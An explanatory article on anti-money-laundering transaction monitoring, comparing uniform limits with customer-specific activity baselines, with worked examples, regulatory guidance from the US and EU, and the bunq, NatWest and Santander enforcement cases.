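# Customer-specific activity baselines and uniform limits in transaction monitoring

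## How banks monitor transactions and what the rules require

Transaction monitoring is a bank's ongoing review of account activity to find transactions that may involve crime, chiefly money laundering and terrorist financing. The law requires banks to monitor transactions and to report their suspicions to the authorities. A large bank handles more payments than its staff could read, so software checks them first, and someone has to decide what the software should flag.

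A bank can set a uniform limit, which is the same for every customer, or it can look for departures from each customer's expected-activity baseline, a description, usually in numbers, of what that customer normally does or is likely to do. Companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks and use tools with little supervision) now face the same choice, though banks have dealt with it for much longer. These companies can compare each agent with its own normal behaviour or hold all agents to one limit.

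### From a payment to a report

Suppose that €20,000 arrives in the account of a student who normally receives about €1,200 a month. (This student and the other customers below are invented.) The payment usually goes through. The monitoring software adds it to the month's total, now €21,200, and compares that total with an alert threshold, the value at which a monitoring rule raises an alert. An alert is a notice that a person or a program should look at the account, not a finding of wrongdoing.

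A reviewer then checks who sent the money, what the student told the bank about work and income when opening the account, and where the money went next. If a parent sent it and the student has paid a year's rent, the reviewer notes the reason and closes the alert as a false positive, which is an alert on innocent activity. But if the sender is a company with no visible link to the student, and €19,000 has left for an account abroad within two days, the student appears to be letting someone else move money through the account. The reviewer passes the case to an investigator, who gathers more evidence and decides whether the bank suspects crime. If it does, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities, who decide what to do next.

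The software selects the activity that staff review, and staff usually decide whether it is suspicious, though some banks also let software close alerts. In June 2026 the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) issued draft guidelines that cover the review of alerts, which the law firm CMS summarises in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Under the draft, firms should assess alerts without undue delay, put the riskier ones first and escalate those that need more analysis. A firm may let software close an alert only if the automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk.

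The review usually comes after the money has moved. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), a trade body's reply to the same draft, explains that most payment firms work this way because checking first would hold up legitimate payments while somebody investigates each alert, a particular problem for instant payments. It adds that some risks show up only in a pattern of several transactions. The association represents firms that would bear the cost of checking earlier, but its second point holds regardless, since nobody can see that a student has forwarded the money until it happens.

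### Three customers and one limit

The table gives monthly incoming payments for the student and for a restaurant and an importer at the same bank. The standard deviation measures how far a typical month is from the mean. If the monthly figures follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 99.7% within three.

| Customer | Mean month | Standard deviation | Chance that an ordinary month exceeds €50,000 | Mean plus three standard deviations |
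|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | €1,200 | €200 | practically zero | €1,800 |
| Restaurant | €40,000 | €6,000 | about 5% | €58,000 |
| Importer | €900,000 | €250,000 | over 99.9% | €1,650,000 |

Now let the bank raise an alert whenever a customer's monthly total passes €50,000. For the importer, that figure lies well below an ordinary month:

(50,000 − 900,000) / 250,000 = −3.4

The threshold is 3.4 standard deviations below the importer's mean, so the importer's ordinary business triggers an alert practically every month. The restaurant exceeds the threshold about once in 21 months, when trade is good. The student's €21,200 in a month is far below the threshold and triggers no alert, although it is the only event in this small bank that deserves a question.

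Changing the limit does not help much. To catch the student, the bank would have to set it below €21,200, but at €20,000 both the restaurant and the importer would trigger an alert virtually every month. To avoid frequent alerts on the importer, the bank could raise the limit to €1.5 million, which the importer would exceed about once in ten years. But the restaurant could then take in a million euros in a month without triggering an alert.

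With a baseline for each customer, the bank can set the alert threshold at, for example, the mean plus three standard deviations, as in the last column. The student's threshold is then €1,800, and the month with the €20,000 payment is 100 standard deviations above the mean. If monthly activity follows a bell curve, an innocent customer of any size exceeds their threshold about once in 740 months.

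Real payments do not follow a bell curve closely, so extreme months are more common than these figures suggest. Restaurants have a busy December, for example, and importers may depend on a few very large invoices. A more important problem for design is that a threshold that rises with a customer's normal activity also lets larger customers hide more money. If €500,000 of criminal money enters the importer's account in an average month, the total comes to €1.4 million, which is two standard deviations above the mean and does not trigger an alert. The uniform limit would trigger one, but it does so for the importer every month, and a reviewer who has closed the last thirty as harmless will probably close this one too.

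### Alerting is different from blocking

People often use "limit" for both an alert threshold, which flags activity for review but doesn't stop it, and a cap, which blocks any transaction that would exceed it. Suppose the restaurant has received €48,000 this month and another €5,000 is on its way. With an alert threshold of €50,000, the payment arrives, the total reaches €53,000 and a reviewer gets an alert. With a cap of €50,000, the bank refuses the payment and the total stays at €48,000.

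Both caps and alert thresholds can be the same for everyone or differ from customer to customer. A bank might base each customer's cap on a baseline, such as three times that customer's average month: €3,600 for the student, €120,000 for the restaurant and €2.7 million for the importer. The €50,000 alert threshold is a uniform limit, and it doesn't block payments. Many arguments about "fixed limits" go wrong because one side means alerts and the other means blocked payments.

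An alert threshold that is too low wastes reviewers' time, while a cap that is too low blocks customers' legitimate payments. A uniform cap of €50,000 would turn away about 94% of the importer's normal receipts, and the importer would find another bank. But a cap stops a payment before the money moves, and an alert on a completed payment often comes too late to recover the money.

Banks can also hold a payment while someone reviews it. The June draft touched on when they should do so. According to the Electronic Money Association, paragraph 61 of the draft referred to a firm's "ability to assess or intervene". The association feared that a supervisor could read this as requiring firms to check in advance every payment they are technically able to stop. It asked AMLA to confirm that firms may choose a mix of checks before and after payment according to risk.

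### Two ways to count false alarms

Banks complain a good deal about false positives, and the figures they quote are hard to compare, because "false-positive rate" can mean two things.

The false-positive share is the fraction of alerts that are false positives. The false-positive rate is the fraction of innocent accounts that trigger an alert, though banks often use this name for the false-positive share. In a month when the student's €20,000 is criminal money and the restaurant's and importer's activity is ordinary and innocent, the uniform €50,000 threshold raises one alert, on the importer. The false-positive share is then 100%, because the only alert is false, and the false-positive rate is 50%, because one of the two innocent accounts triggered an alert.

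At a realistic scale the two numbers drift much further apart. Imagine a bank with 100,000 accounts, of which criminals use 100. In one month its monitoring picks out 80 of those 100 and, by mistake, 1% of the 99,900 innocent accounts, with one alert for each account:

- False-positive rate: 999 / 99,900 = 1%
- False-positive share: 999 / (999 + 80) = about 93%

Both figures describe the same system in the same month. One makes it sound precise and the other makes it sound hopeless. The share is so high because criminal accounts are rare. Write *p* for the fraction of accounts in criminal use, *d* for the fraction of those that the system catches, and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

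share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *d p*]

If the number of criminal accounts falls from 100 to 50 and nothing else changes, the share of alerts that are false rises to about 96%, although the system works as well as before. A bank with fewer criminal customers will therefore report a higher share of false alerts than a bank with more, even if both use the same software.

The share measures how much of the reviewers' work goes to false alerts. The rate measures how often the system flags innocent customers. The rate is better for comparing two systems at banks with different customers, provided that it appears alongside *d*, because a system that never raises an alert has a false-positive rate of zero.

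Both numbers are less reliable than they look. A bank can count the alerts that its reviewers closed, but a closed alert means only that the reviewer found no reason for suspicion. The bank knows nothing about the criminal accounts that raised no alert, so it usually has to guess *d*.

### What US rules ask for

US law uses both approaches. The uniform limit is the cash-reporting threshold. For decades, banks have had to file a report when one person's cash transactions in a day total more than $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious, except for certain exempt customers. A restaurant that deposits $12,000 in cash after a good weekend gets a report, and so does one that deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. The law doesn't block either restaurant's deposits. Deposits below the threshold can still be suspicious. A $9,000 deposit needs no cash report, but the bank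 may well need to ask about it if the customer never handles cash, and a string of deposits just under $10,000 is a familiar warning sign.

The rules set no such figure for suspicious activity. The basic duty comes from a rule on customer due diligence, which means finding out who a customer is and what the account is for. FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, put the rule into effect in July 2016 and gave banks until May 2018 to comply. A bank must understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile, and it must monitor the relationship to identify and report suspicious transactions.

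FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, a chapter of the US bank examiners' manual, shows most clearly how the two duties connect. (The FFIEC is the council through which federal bank supervisors agree on common standards.) Under this chapter, a bank is expected to use what it knows about a customer to understand which transactions would be normal for that customer, "as a baseline against which suspicious transactions are identified". On this reading, a bank that applied only the €50,000 rule above would have difficulty satisfying its examiner, because the rule treats a student and an importer the same.

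The FFIEC chapter still gives banks a lot of discretion. It doesn't prescribe a formula for the baseline or a number of standard deviations. A bank may base its understanding of certain lower-risk customers on the category of customer, the type of account or the product, so it could give all its student accounts the same expected range without studying each student. The chapter sets no compulsory risk categories, and examiners are to look mainly at whether the bank's process works. If the process is sound and the bank followed it, they should not criticise a decision about an individual customer unless it weakens the whole programme or there are signs of bad faith.

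The manual uses "customer risk profile" as another name for a risk rating, a judgement of how likely it is that somebody will misuse the account. Expected activity can feed into this rating, but the rating is different from the expected-activity baseline. The bank uses the rating to decide how closely to watch the account and the baseline to decide what to watch for. The importer may have a high rating because of the countries it trades with, even if its activity is regular from month to month.

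These rules may change. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for anti-money-laundering programs, the policies, staff and controls through which a bank meets its duties. It also has a proposal on customer due diligence itself. In *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, Díaz Santos (2026) takes this second proposal as a sign that due diligence is becoming continuous, but wrote the piece for ThetaRay, which sells monitoring software and would gain from such a shift. Both proposals could affect the baseline, because the regulation that the FFIEC chapter cites for it is part of the rules on anti-money-laundering programs. Banks work under the existing rule until FinCEN has issued a final one and its compliance date has come. Last time, that date came 22 months after the rule took effect.

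### What EU rules ask for

The EU is replacing differing national laws with a single regulation, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, and a European supervisor, AMLA. According to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), the new regime takes effect on 10 July 2027. Article 26 of the regulation requires banks and other firms to monitor their business relationships and leaves the details to AMLA's guidelines. AMLA (2026) defines monitoring as keeping customer information up to date and watching transactions and activities over time to detect unusual ones. AMLA published draft guidelines on 3 June 2026, took comments until 3 September and issued the final version on 2 December.

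The guidelines are general, partly because they cover many kinds of firm. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) presents them as core principles for both financial and non-financial firms, so the same text has to serve a bank with millions of payments a day and a notary with a few dozen clients. CMS reports that under the draft, firms would have to base their monitoring on the risks and size of their business and on what they know about their customers. They would have to monitor riskier relationships more closely, for instance by tightening the monitoring parameters. In practice, a bank could set the alert threshold at two standard deviations for a high-risk importer and three for an ordinary one, or €1.4 million instead of €1.65 million. Firms could monitor by hand or with software, as long as they could explain the method,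 tested it regularly and documented it. Owning advanced technology would not count as proof that the monitoring worked.

Paragraph 34(d) of the draft came closest to the idea of a baseline. It required monitoring to be able to find transactions "that materially deviate from expected behaviour". The Electronic Money Association objected to the word "materially". It argued that national supervisors would interpret the word differently without a definition, and that AMLA should describe the outcome it wanted.

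The three customers show that this was more than a lawyer's quibble. Let each of them receive 25% more than usual in one month:

| Customer | Extra money | Distance above the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Student | €300 | 1.5 |
| Restaurant | €10,000 | 1.7 |
| Importer | €225,000 | 0.9 |

The three deviations are equal in percentage terms, but the importer's is by far the largest in euros and the smallest in standard deviations. A supervisor who measures in euros and a bank that measures in standard deviations could both apply the word "materially" in good faith and disagree about every alert. Defining the word would make firms easier to compare, but would almost inevitably favour one measure over the others for businesses as different as a card issuer and a law office, which is a fair reason for a regulator not to define it. A bank subject to such wording should record which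 measure it uses and why.

The association also asked for the removal of a sentence in paragraph 34(e) of the draft. It required monitoring to pick up patterns, behaviours or linkages that might point to the evasion of targeted financial sanctions, which are asset freezes and similar measures against named persons. The association argued that the regulation does not demand this and that screening names against sanctions lists is the main defence. The final guidelines keep the requirement, now in paragraph 42, and specify evasion "through intermediaries, ownership or control structures" (quoted in Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*). The paragraph numbers have changed since June, so a bank that drew up its requirements from the draft needs to check each of them, including those on expected behaviour, against the December text.

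Abbott Pugh, who writes about company-ownership data, also points to paragraph 50 of the final guidelines, on detecting networks that may indicate attempts to hide ownership, control or the purpose of an activity. Neither a uniform limit nor a baseline for a single account can detect such networks. Suppose that twelve students each receive €500 more than usual in the same month and send it on to the same stranger. Each student's monthly total is about €1,700, under the personal threshold of €1,800 and far below €50,000. The bank will discover that the stranger has collected €6,000 only if it looks at the twelve accounts together.

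## Recording expected activity when an account is opened

A new account has no payments to learn from. The restaurant's mean of €40,000 a month and standard deviation of €6,000 come from its past activity. Until a new restaurant has a payment history, the bank has to rely on the stated profile, which is what the customer declares at the start, and on what it can infer from the type of customer and account.

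### From an answer to a test

For higher-risk customers, FFIEC suggests that a bank may ask about, among other things, the source of the customer's funds and wealth, the occupation or trade, how far the business is from the bank, expected volumes at home and abroad, total sales, the use of cash, and the main customers and suppliers.

An answer on a form is of little use to monitoring software until somebody turns it into a value that the software can compare with payments. "Some payments abroad" cannot trigger an alert, but "Italy, up to €3,000 a month" can. Here is a completed profile for the restaurant, with invented answers and tolerances:

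| Field | Owner's answer | The system raises an alert if |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Daily running of one restaurant | More than 80% of a month's receipts leave within two days of arriving |
| Trade | Restaurant with 40 seats | The bank's trade code differs from the one in the company register |
| Turnover | €480,000 a year, with €52,000 in December, the best month | Receipts exceed €60,000 in a month |
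| Cash | About 30% of takings | Cash exceeds 45% of receipts, or €20,000, in a month |
| Countries | Home country, plus about €2,000 a month to an Italian wine merchant | More than €3,000 a month goes to Italy, or any payment over €500 involves another country |
| Main payers | Card processor (€26,000 a month), delivery service (€2,000) | Any other payer sends more than €5,000 in a month |
| Main payees | Landlord (€4,500), wholesaler (€11,000), wages (€14,000) | A new payee receives more than €5,000 in a month |

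The turnover threshold is the stated monthly average plus half:

€480,000 / 12 × 1.5 = €60,000

The bank uses a percentage because it has no standard deviation yet, and it chose 50% so that an ordinary December would not trigger an alert. The result is close to the €58,000 that the bank will later calculate from the restaurant's own history.

Reviewers can use the other fields to spot changes that don't show in the total. Suppose the restaurant receives €44,000 in a month, of which €24,000 is cash. The total is well within the normal range, but cash makes up 55% of it instead of 30%. A reviewer would expect to see this if card takings had fallen by nearly a third and somebody were adding criminal money to the till.

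### When the type of customer is enough

Under the FFIEC chapter, a bank can rely on the type of customer, account or product instead of getting all these answers from certain lower-risk customers. FinCEN's proposal of 17 November 2026 does not seem to change this, since the revisions described in ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) concern information about the owners of companies.

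Whether knowing a customer's type is enough depends largely on how much customers of that type differ. Suppose that nearly all of a bank's students receive less than €2,500 a month. If the bank sets that as the threshold for every student account, a student who normally receives €1,200 could receive another €1,300 without triggering an alert, which is tolerable. Restaurants vary much more. If the largest one at the bank takes €300,000 a month, a threshold that suits all of them would let the restaurant above take an extra €260,000 a month without triggering an alert.

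The bank also has to know that the customer belongs to the type. A student can show proof of enrolment, but writing "translation service" on a form doesn't prove that the customer runs one.

Article 25 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation lists what a firm should find out, where necessary, about a relationship's purpose and intended nature: its purpose and economic rationale, the estimated amounts, the source and destination of the funds, and the customer's business or occupation. This list closely matches the fields in the table, but it does not include the share of cash or the names of payers and payees as separate items.

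AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) give more detail on the information that firms must collect for standard, simplified and enhanced due diligence. AMLA completed the draft on 30 September after receiving 325 responses to its consultation. It chose not to repeat provisions of the regulation that were already detailed enough, so a bank designing its form needs to read the two together. AMLA also left firms considerable flexibility to choose the most effective and proportionate measures from the options in the draft.

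The standards are not yet binding because the European Commission still has to adopt them. AMLA proposes that they apply six months after they enter into force, so they would have to enter into force by about 10 January 2027 to apply from the same day as the regulation.

### Must the bank ask? The bunq case

In 2019 De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, ordered the online bank bunq to change how it determined what customers wanted their accounts for. bunq had been assigning each new retail customer a "regular user profile" instead of asking them. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives example values for this profile: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq had derived the profile from its own customer data, and the vast majority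 of its customers fitted it. If a customer stopped fitting it, bunq asked questions and adjusted the profile where necessary.

For most customers, then, bunq's baseline was a uniform limit, even though the bank asked about their expected activity when they opened an account. A customer who made 20 payments a month and one who made 140 had the same profile, and the bank contacted neither of them.

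Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* sets out DNB's objections. Dutch law requires a bank to determine the purpose and intended nature of a relationship before it begins. In DNB's view, bunq had obtained no specific information from the customer, so it had only assumed the purpose and learned it only later, from monitoring. DNB also argued that a bank which gives all its retail customers the same profile cannot tell which transactions are unusual for any one of them. According to Computable, DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer explicitly about the purpose. bunq replied that it could get the information in other ways, such as analysing the data its app sent with the application.

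The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, sided with bunq on this point on 18 October 2022. It held that the law requires a bank to determine the purpose but does not prescribe how, and that a reasoned assumption could be enough to assess a customer's risks. After accepting the profile, the tribunal also rejected DNB's argument that bunq could not monitor transactions against it. DNB lost on existing business customers too. Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB* quotes the tribunal's finding that DNB had not made clear why bunq needed to ask them additional questions.

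bunq did not win everything. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists the breaches that the tribunal did find proven, which concerned the source of customers' money, the identity of the ultimate owners behind them, and checks on politically exposed persons (people with important public functions, and so a higher risk of corruption). A bank that infers the purpose of an account may therefore still have to ask where the money comes from.

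The tribunal found only that DNB had not proved its case against one bank's method under one Dutch statute, not that inferring expected activity works as well as asking customers about it. The same dispute could arise under the new EU regulation, which lists information to obtain "where necessary".

Bird & Bird welcomes the ruling, arguing that monitoring usually gives a bank much more accurate information than a customer's advance statement. That is probably true of honest customers, who often don't know how they will use an account. But unless customers state what they expect to do, the bank can't check whether their later activity contradicts it. A profile inferred from data also fits only customers who resemble the people in that data.

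DNB later found an example of the second problem at bunq. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision on bunq's objection to a later fine, describes a minor's account that raised no alert in the software, although DNB considered its volume far too high for a child. bunq answered that the volume was not remarkable enough to trigger an alert and that cash withdrawals had stayed within the expected profile. It has since developed extra monitoring rules for minors. The €2.6 million fine was for weak monitoring of four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq took the matter to court in November 2025.

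### NatWest and Fowler Oldfield

Asking customers what activity they expect can produce a profile that data on similar customers would not have suggested. Fowler Oldfield, a small company that bought and sold gold, opened an account at NatWest in November 2011. Its stated profile was that it expected sales of £15 million a year and that the bank would handle no cash for it. A system could easily have tested the account's activity against both values.

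The judge who sentenced the bank, Cockerill (2021), in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, gives the actual figures. Over about five years the company deposited some £365 million, of which about £264 million was cash. That is £73 million a year on average, nearly five times the stated turnover. (About £66.5 million of it arrived after police had told the bank about their investigation and the bank had agreed to cooperate.)

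The profile was out of date within weeks, when the company began withdrawing cash through a NatWest scheme. A later review recorded predicted turnover of £30 million for the year and £18 million of cash transactions in twelve months. In November 2013 the company, which had been receiving electronic payments and withdrawing cash, began receiving cash and sending electronic payments to gold suppliers.

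Testing deposits against the "no cash" answer would have shown the change at once. From January 2012 until early November 2013, the company deposited a little over £170,000 in cash, an average of less than £8,000 a month. It deposited £148,760 in November 2013 and £2.35 million in June 2014, and up to £1.8 million a day at the peak.

Turnover would have been a poorer guide. The original forecast of £15 million a year was £1.25 million a month. Electronic receipts already exceeded that before the change, averaging about £1.6 million a month, so a reviewer would have been used to seeing alerts. The revised forecast of £30 million a year was £2.5 million a month, and cash deposits alone were still below that in June 2014.

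Inferring expected activity from similar customers might well have failed too, because many gold dealers handle a lot of cash. A NatWest reviewer finally looked at the account's cash in March 2016 and described the high levels as "common to the sector". That may have been true, but this customer had said there would be no cash.

None of the monitoring rules that Cockerill describes compared deposits with the stated profile. Even a rule for cash would have missed part of the money, because the software recorded cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheques. The bank had also changed the company's recorded trade from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores", which may be why a bulk exercise lowered the company's risk rating from high to low in December 2013, a month after the cash began to arrive.

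Staff made 11 internal reports between November 2013 and June 2016, and the software raised 10 alerts. But the investigators neither had nor asked for the forms that described the customer's business, and they relied too much on the relationship manager's explanations. Closing the alerts also made later ones less likely, because the algorithm learned from the closures. The bank filed no suspicious activity report on Fowler Oldfield itself until the police contacted it in June 2016, 31 months after the change.

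So the stated profile was good enough to expose the problem, but NatWest did not keep it up to date, connect it to the software or show it to the people who reviewed the alerts. The bank pleaded guilty to three offences, and Cockerill fined it £264.8 million. It was the first criminal conviction of a bank under the 2007 money-laundering regulations.

### Santander UK

At Santander UK, the stated profiles were often wrong and were not connected to the monitoring software. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £107.8 million for failings between 2012 and 2017 in its controls on small-business customers (those expecting annual turnover below £250,000). The bank's application form asked for expected turnover and monthly deposits. But the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) found that the software, which worked mainly on fixed rules, did not take in expected turnover, occupation or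 the nature of the business.

The notice describes six customers that turned out to be money service businesses, firms that transmit money or change currency for others. These are the five for which it gives a stated figure:

| Customer and stated business | Stated activity | Actual activity | First automated alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, translation | £5,000 a month | Over £1.5 million in November 2013 | November 2013, six months after opening |
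| B, translation | £15,000 a month | £145,000 in October 2013 | None in four and a half years |
| D, software publishing | £250,000 a year | Over £4 million in 2014 | October 2015, 27 months after opening |
| E, management of holding companies | £250,000 a year | £4.9 million in 2013 | None in three years |
| F, cargo handling | £45,000 a year | About £107,000 a year | None in four years |

Suppose the bank had raised an alert at three times the stated monthly figure. The threshold for customer B would have been £45,000, and the account would have passed it in October 2013, if not before. The threshold for D and E would have been £62,500. E took in £1.4 million in the last three months of 2012, or about £467,000 a month, so it would have triggered an alert almost immediately. F averaged about £8,900 a month, which is below its threshold of £11,250, but a yearly test at twice the stated turnover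 would have caught it.

A better baseline would have helped least with Customer A, the most notorious of the six. Activity on the account matched expectations for five months, until large payments began in mid-October 2013. A £15,000 threshold would have flagged them immediately, and the bank's £1.5 million rule flagged them only a few weeks later, in November.

Because of a backlog, nobody investigated the alert until 3 March 2014, by which time about £26 million had passed through the account. The investigator looked up the stated turnover by hand, saw that the customer had misrepresented its business, suspected money laundering and recommended closing the account, but it stayed open. A second investigator reached the same conclusion that autumn and wrongly assumed that the closure was under way.

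The bank decided to close the account in April 2015 but had not done so by September, when a law enforcement agency asked it to keep the account open. It closed the account in 2017, after the FCA had written to it and about 40 months after the first alert. By then about £269 million had passed through the account, roughly £243 million of it after the first investigation.

Customer A's profile was false from the start, and the bank could have discovered this on the first day from the documents it collected. These included a company-register entry for financial intermediation, a website address containing "FX" (foreign exchange) and an insurance document for a travel agency. Staff had to verify the nature of a business only if its trade code or another checklist answer carried a higher risk, and translation did not. The trade codes were also unreliable for other customers. When the bank compared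 them with the company register for 51,600 business customers in 2017, 38% did not match.

The bank did not correct the record even after discovering the lie. In February 2015, after two investigations, an internal report still listed the customer's business as secretarial and translation work.

### Guesses, lies and ranges that are too wide

Most wrong answers are honest guesses. Suppose the restaurant's owner, who had never run one, had guessed receipts of €30,000 a month. With the same 50% margin, the alert threshold would be €45,000. The restaurant's true mean is €40,000, so its receipts would exceed the threshold in about one month in five, and after a few such alerts somebody would correct the figure.

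A guess that is too high does more harm, because nothing draws attention to it. If the owner had said €80,000, the threshold would be €120,000, and an extra €80,000 could arrive in an average month without an alert. A bank should therefore mark a stated figure as an estimate and set a date to compare it with actual receipts, even if the account has never triggered an alert.

Customers who lie about their expected turnover may overstate or understate it. A customer who expects the bank to check payments against the form has a reason to overstate it. Customer A understated it, because a small translation business could open an account with few questions, whereas a money service business needed approval from senior staff.

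The bank can catch some of the overstatements with a rough calculation. Suppose the restaurant has 40 seats, charges €25 a meal and opens 25 days a month. Monthly receipts of €40,000 then mean 1,600 meals, or 64 a day, which is a believable 1.6 per seat. An owner who declared €150,000 would need to serve 240 meals a day, or six per seat, and the bank should ask to see accounts or card-processing statements before entering that figure in the system.

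Even an honest answer is of little use if the range is too wide. One of the four customers involved in the case that led to bunq's 2025 fine traded in second-hand luxury watches. DNB found that the customer's transaction profile gave an expected volume of €1 million to €5 million, which DNB understood to be per month, while other documents gave €350,000 to €1 million a month. A monthly volume of €3 million would be normal under the first range but three times the maximum under the second.

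The wider range would also let a dealer who actually trades €1.2 million a month add €3.8 million without exceeding it. A bank can avoid much of this by asking for figures for a typical month and the highest month it should expect, and recording both in one place with the currency, period, date and source of each figure.

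## Comparing an account with its own past and with its peers

After a few months of payments, a bank no longer depends on what the customer said at the start and can estimate normal activity from the account's own history or from the accounts of similar customers. In their review *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) write that detection tools essentially compare observed data with expected values, and that these values can come from either source. *Detection of money laundering groups using supervised learning in networks* (2016) describes the same two sources in systems that look for money laundering.

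The comparison produces a deviation score, which measures how far the observed activity is from the baseline. Bolton and Hand point out that even a very high score seldom proves fraud on its own. Computer security researchers adopted the idea early. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a model that detects intruders by comparing each user's logged activity with a statistical profile of that user's past behaviour.

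### Choosing what to measure

The total received in a month is the obvious quantity, but it is rarely enough. Here are five quantities for the student from the first section, in the version of the story where a company sent the €20,000 and most of it left for an account abroad:

| Quantity | Usual month | Month with the €20,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Money received | €1,200 | €21,200 |
| Number of payments received | 3 | 4 |
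| Share of receipts in cash | 0% | 0% |
| New payers and payees | 1 | 3 |
| Share of receipts sent on within two days | 10% | 90% |

A bank that counted only payments or cash would notice nothing. The speed of onward transfer stands out, but a student who paid a year's rent with a parent's money would produce a similar figure. A reviewer therefore still has to look at where the money went.

The bank must also decide whether to score single transactions, accounts or customers. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, note that a single transaction is often not enough to identify money laundering, and that a system can summarise a whole account or client instead. If the student received a third of the money in each of three accounts, the customer's total would still be €21,200.

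### Choosing the window

The window is the period over which the bank adds up activity. A short window is better for finding a sudden burst and a long one for finding a small excess that continues. If the student's months vary independently, the standard deviation of a 12-month total is €200 × √12, or about €693. The scores, in standard deviations above the mean, are then:

| Extra money | Highest score over one month | Score over 12 months |
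|---|---|---|
| One payment of €20,000 | 100 | 29 |
| €300 every month | 1.5 | 5.2 |

A bank can run both tests. With an alert threshold of three standard deviations, the monthly test would never flag the €300, and the yearly test might not flag the €20,000 until months after it had left the account.

Calendar-month totals can miss a surge in payments that spans the end of a month. Suppose the restaurant, with its mean of €40,000 and threshold of €58,000, receives an extra €16,000 on 31 March and another €16,000 on 1 April. Each month totals €56,000, so neither triggers an alert. A rolling 30-day window would include both payments, total about €72,000 and trigger an alert. But the payments would stay in the window for weeks, so the system needs a rule to avoid repeating the alert every day.

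### Calculating the score

The standard score is the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If *x* is this month's total, *m* the mean of earlier months and *s* their standard deviation, then

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Its weakness is that a few extreme months can distort both *m* and *s*. The robust version uses the median, which is the middle value when the months are in order of size, and the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, take each month's distance from the median, ignore the sign, and take the median of those distances. Then

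*r* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the bottom of the fraction equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. These are the last 12 monthly totals for the three customers, from lowest to highest, in thousands of euros:

| Customer | Monthly totals |
|---|---|
| Student | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.15, 1.15, 1.25, 1.25, 1.35, 1.40, 1.45, 1.50 |
| Restaurant | 31, 34, 35, 35, 38, 39, 40, 42, 42, 46, 46, 52 |
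| Importer | 600, 700, 750, 800, 800, 800, 825, 850, 925, 1,025, 1,200, 1,525 |

For the restaurant, the two middle values are 39 and 40, so the median is €39,500. The distances from it range from €500 to €12,500, and their median is €4,500. If the restaurant receives €53,000 this month, the robust score is 13,500 / (1.4826 × 4,500) = 2.0. The other two customers work the same way:

| Customer | This month | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard score | Median | MAD | Robust score |
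|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | €21,200 | €1,200 | €200 | 100 | €1,200 | €175 | 77 |
| Restaurant | €53,000 | €40,000 | €6,000 | 2.2 | €39,500 | €4,500 | 2.0 |
| Importer | €1,400,000 | €900,000 | €250,000 | 2.0 | €812,500 | €87,500 | 4.5 |

The two methods agree about the student and the restaurant but not about the importer, whose total includes €500,000 of criminal money. The importer's two largest months inflate the standard deviation but barely affect the MAD, so only the robust score flags the total. However, it would also have flagged the importer's innocent month of €1,525,000, with a score of 5.5.

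The robust version is most useful when the account's history already includes criminal activity. Suppose a reviewer wrongly closes the alert on the student, and the €21,200 month replaces an old month of €1,150 in the history. The mean rises to about €2,870 and the standard deviation to about €5,780, which raises the threshold from €1,800 to about €20,200. If another €15,000 then arrived in an ordinary month, that month's standard score would be only 2.3. Its robust score would be 50, because the median has moved to only €1,250 and the MAD to €200.

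Including the month under test in its own baseline is also a mistake. If the baseline has *n* months, including the one under test, the standard score can't exceed (*n* − 1) / √*n*, however large the payment. For ten months the maximum is 2.85, so a system with a threshold of three standard deviations would never raise an alert.

### Skewed amounts, seasons and very regular accounts

The importer's monthly totals are skewed, with many moderate ones and a few very large ones. A common remedy is to score the logarithm of the amount, so that a doubling counts the same whether the account is large or small. The importer's €1,525,000 month then scores 2.2 instead of 2.5, and the threshold of three standard deviations rises from €1.65 million to about €1.84 million. Logarithms reduce false positives on skewed accounts, but they also let a launderer move almost €200,000 more in a month before reaching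 the threshold. The bank has to treat months without any payments separately, because zero has no logarithm.

Seasons cause a different problem. The restaurant's best month was December, with €52,000, and its worst was January, with €31,000. A year-round threshold of €58,000 leaves room for an extra €6,000 in December and €27,000 in January, so a launderer could add the most money in the quietest month. The bank could compare each January only with earlier Januaries, but after one year it has just one, and it can't calculate a standard deviation from a single value.

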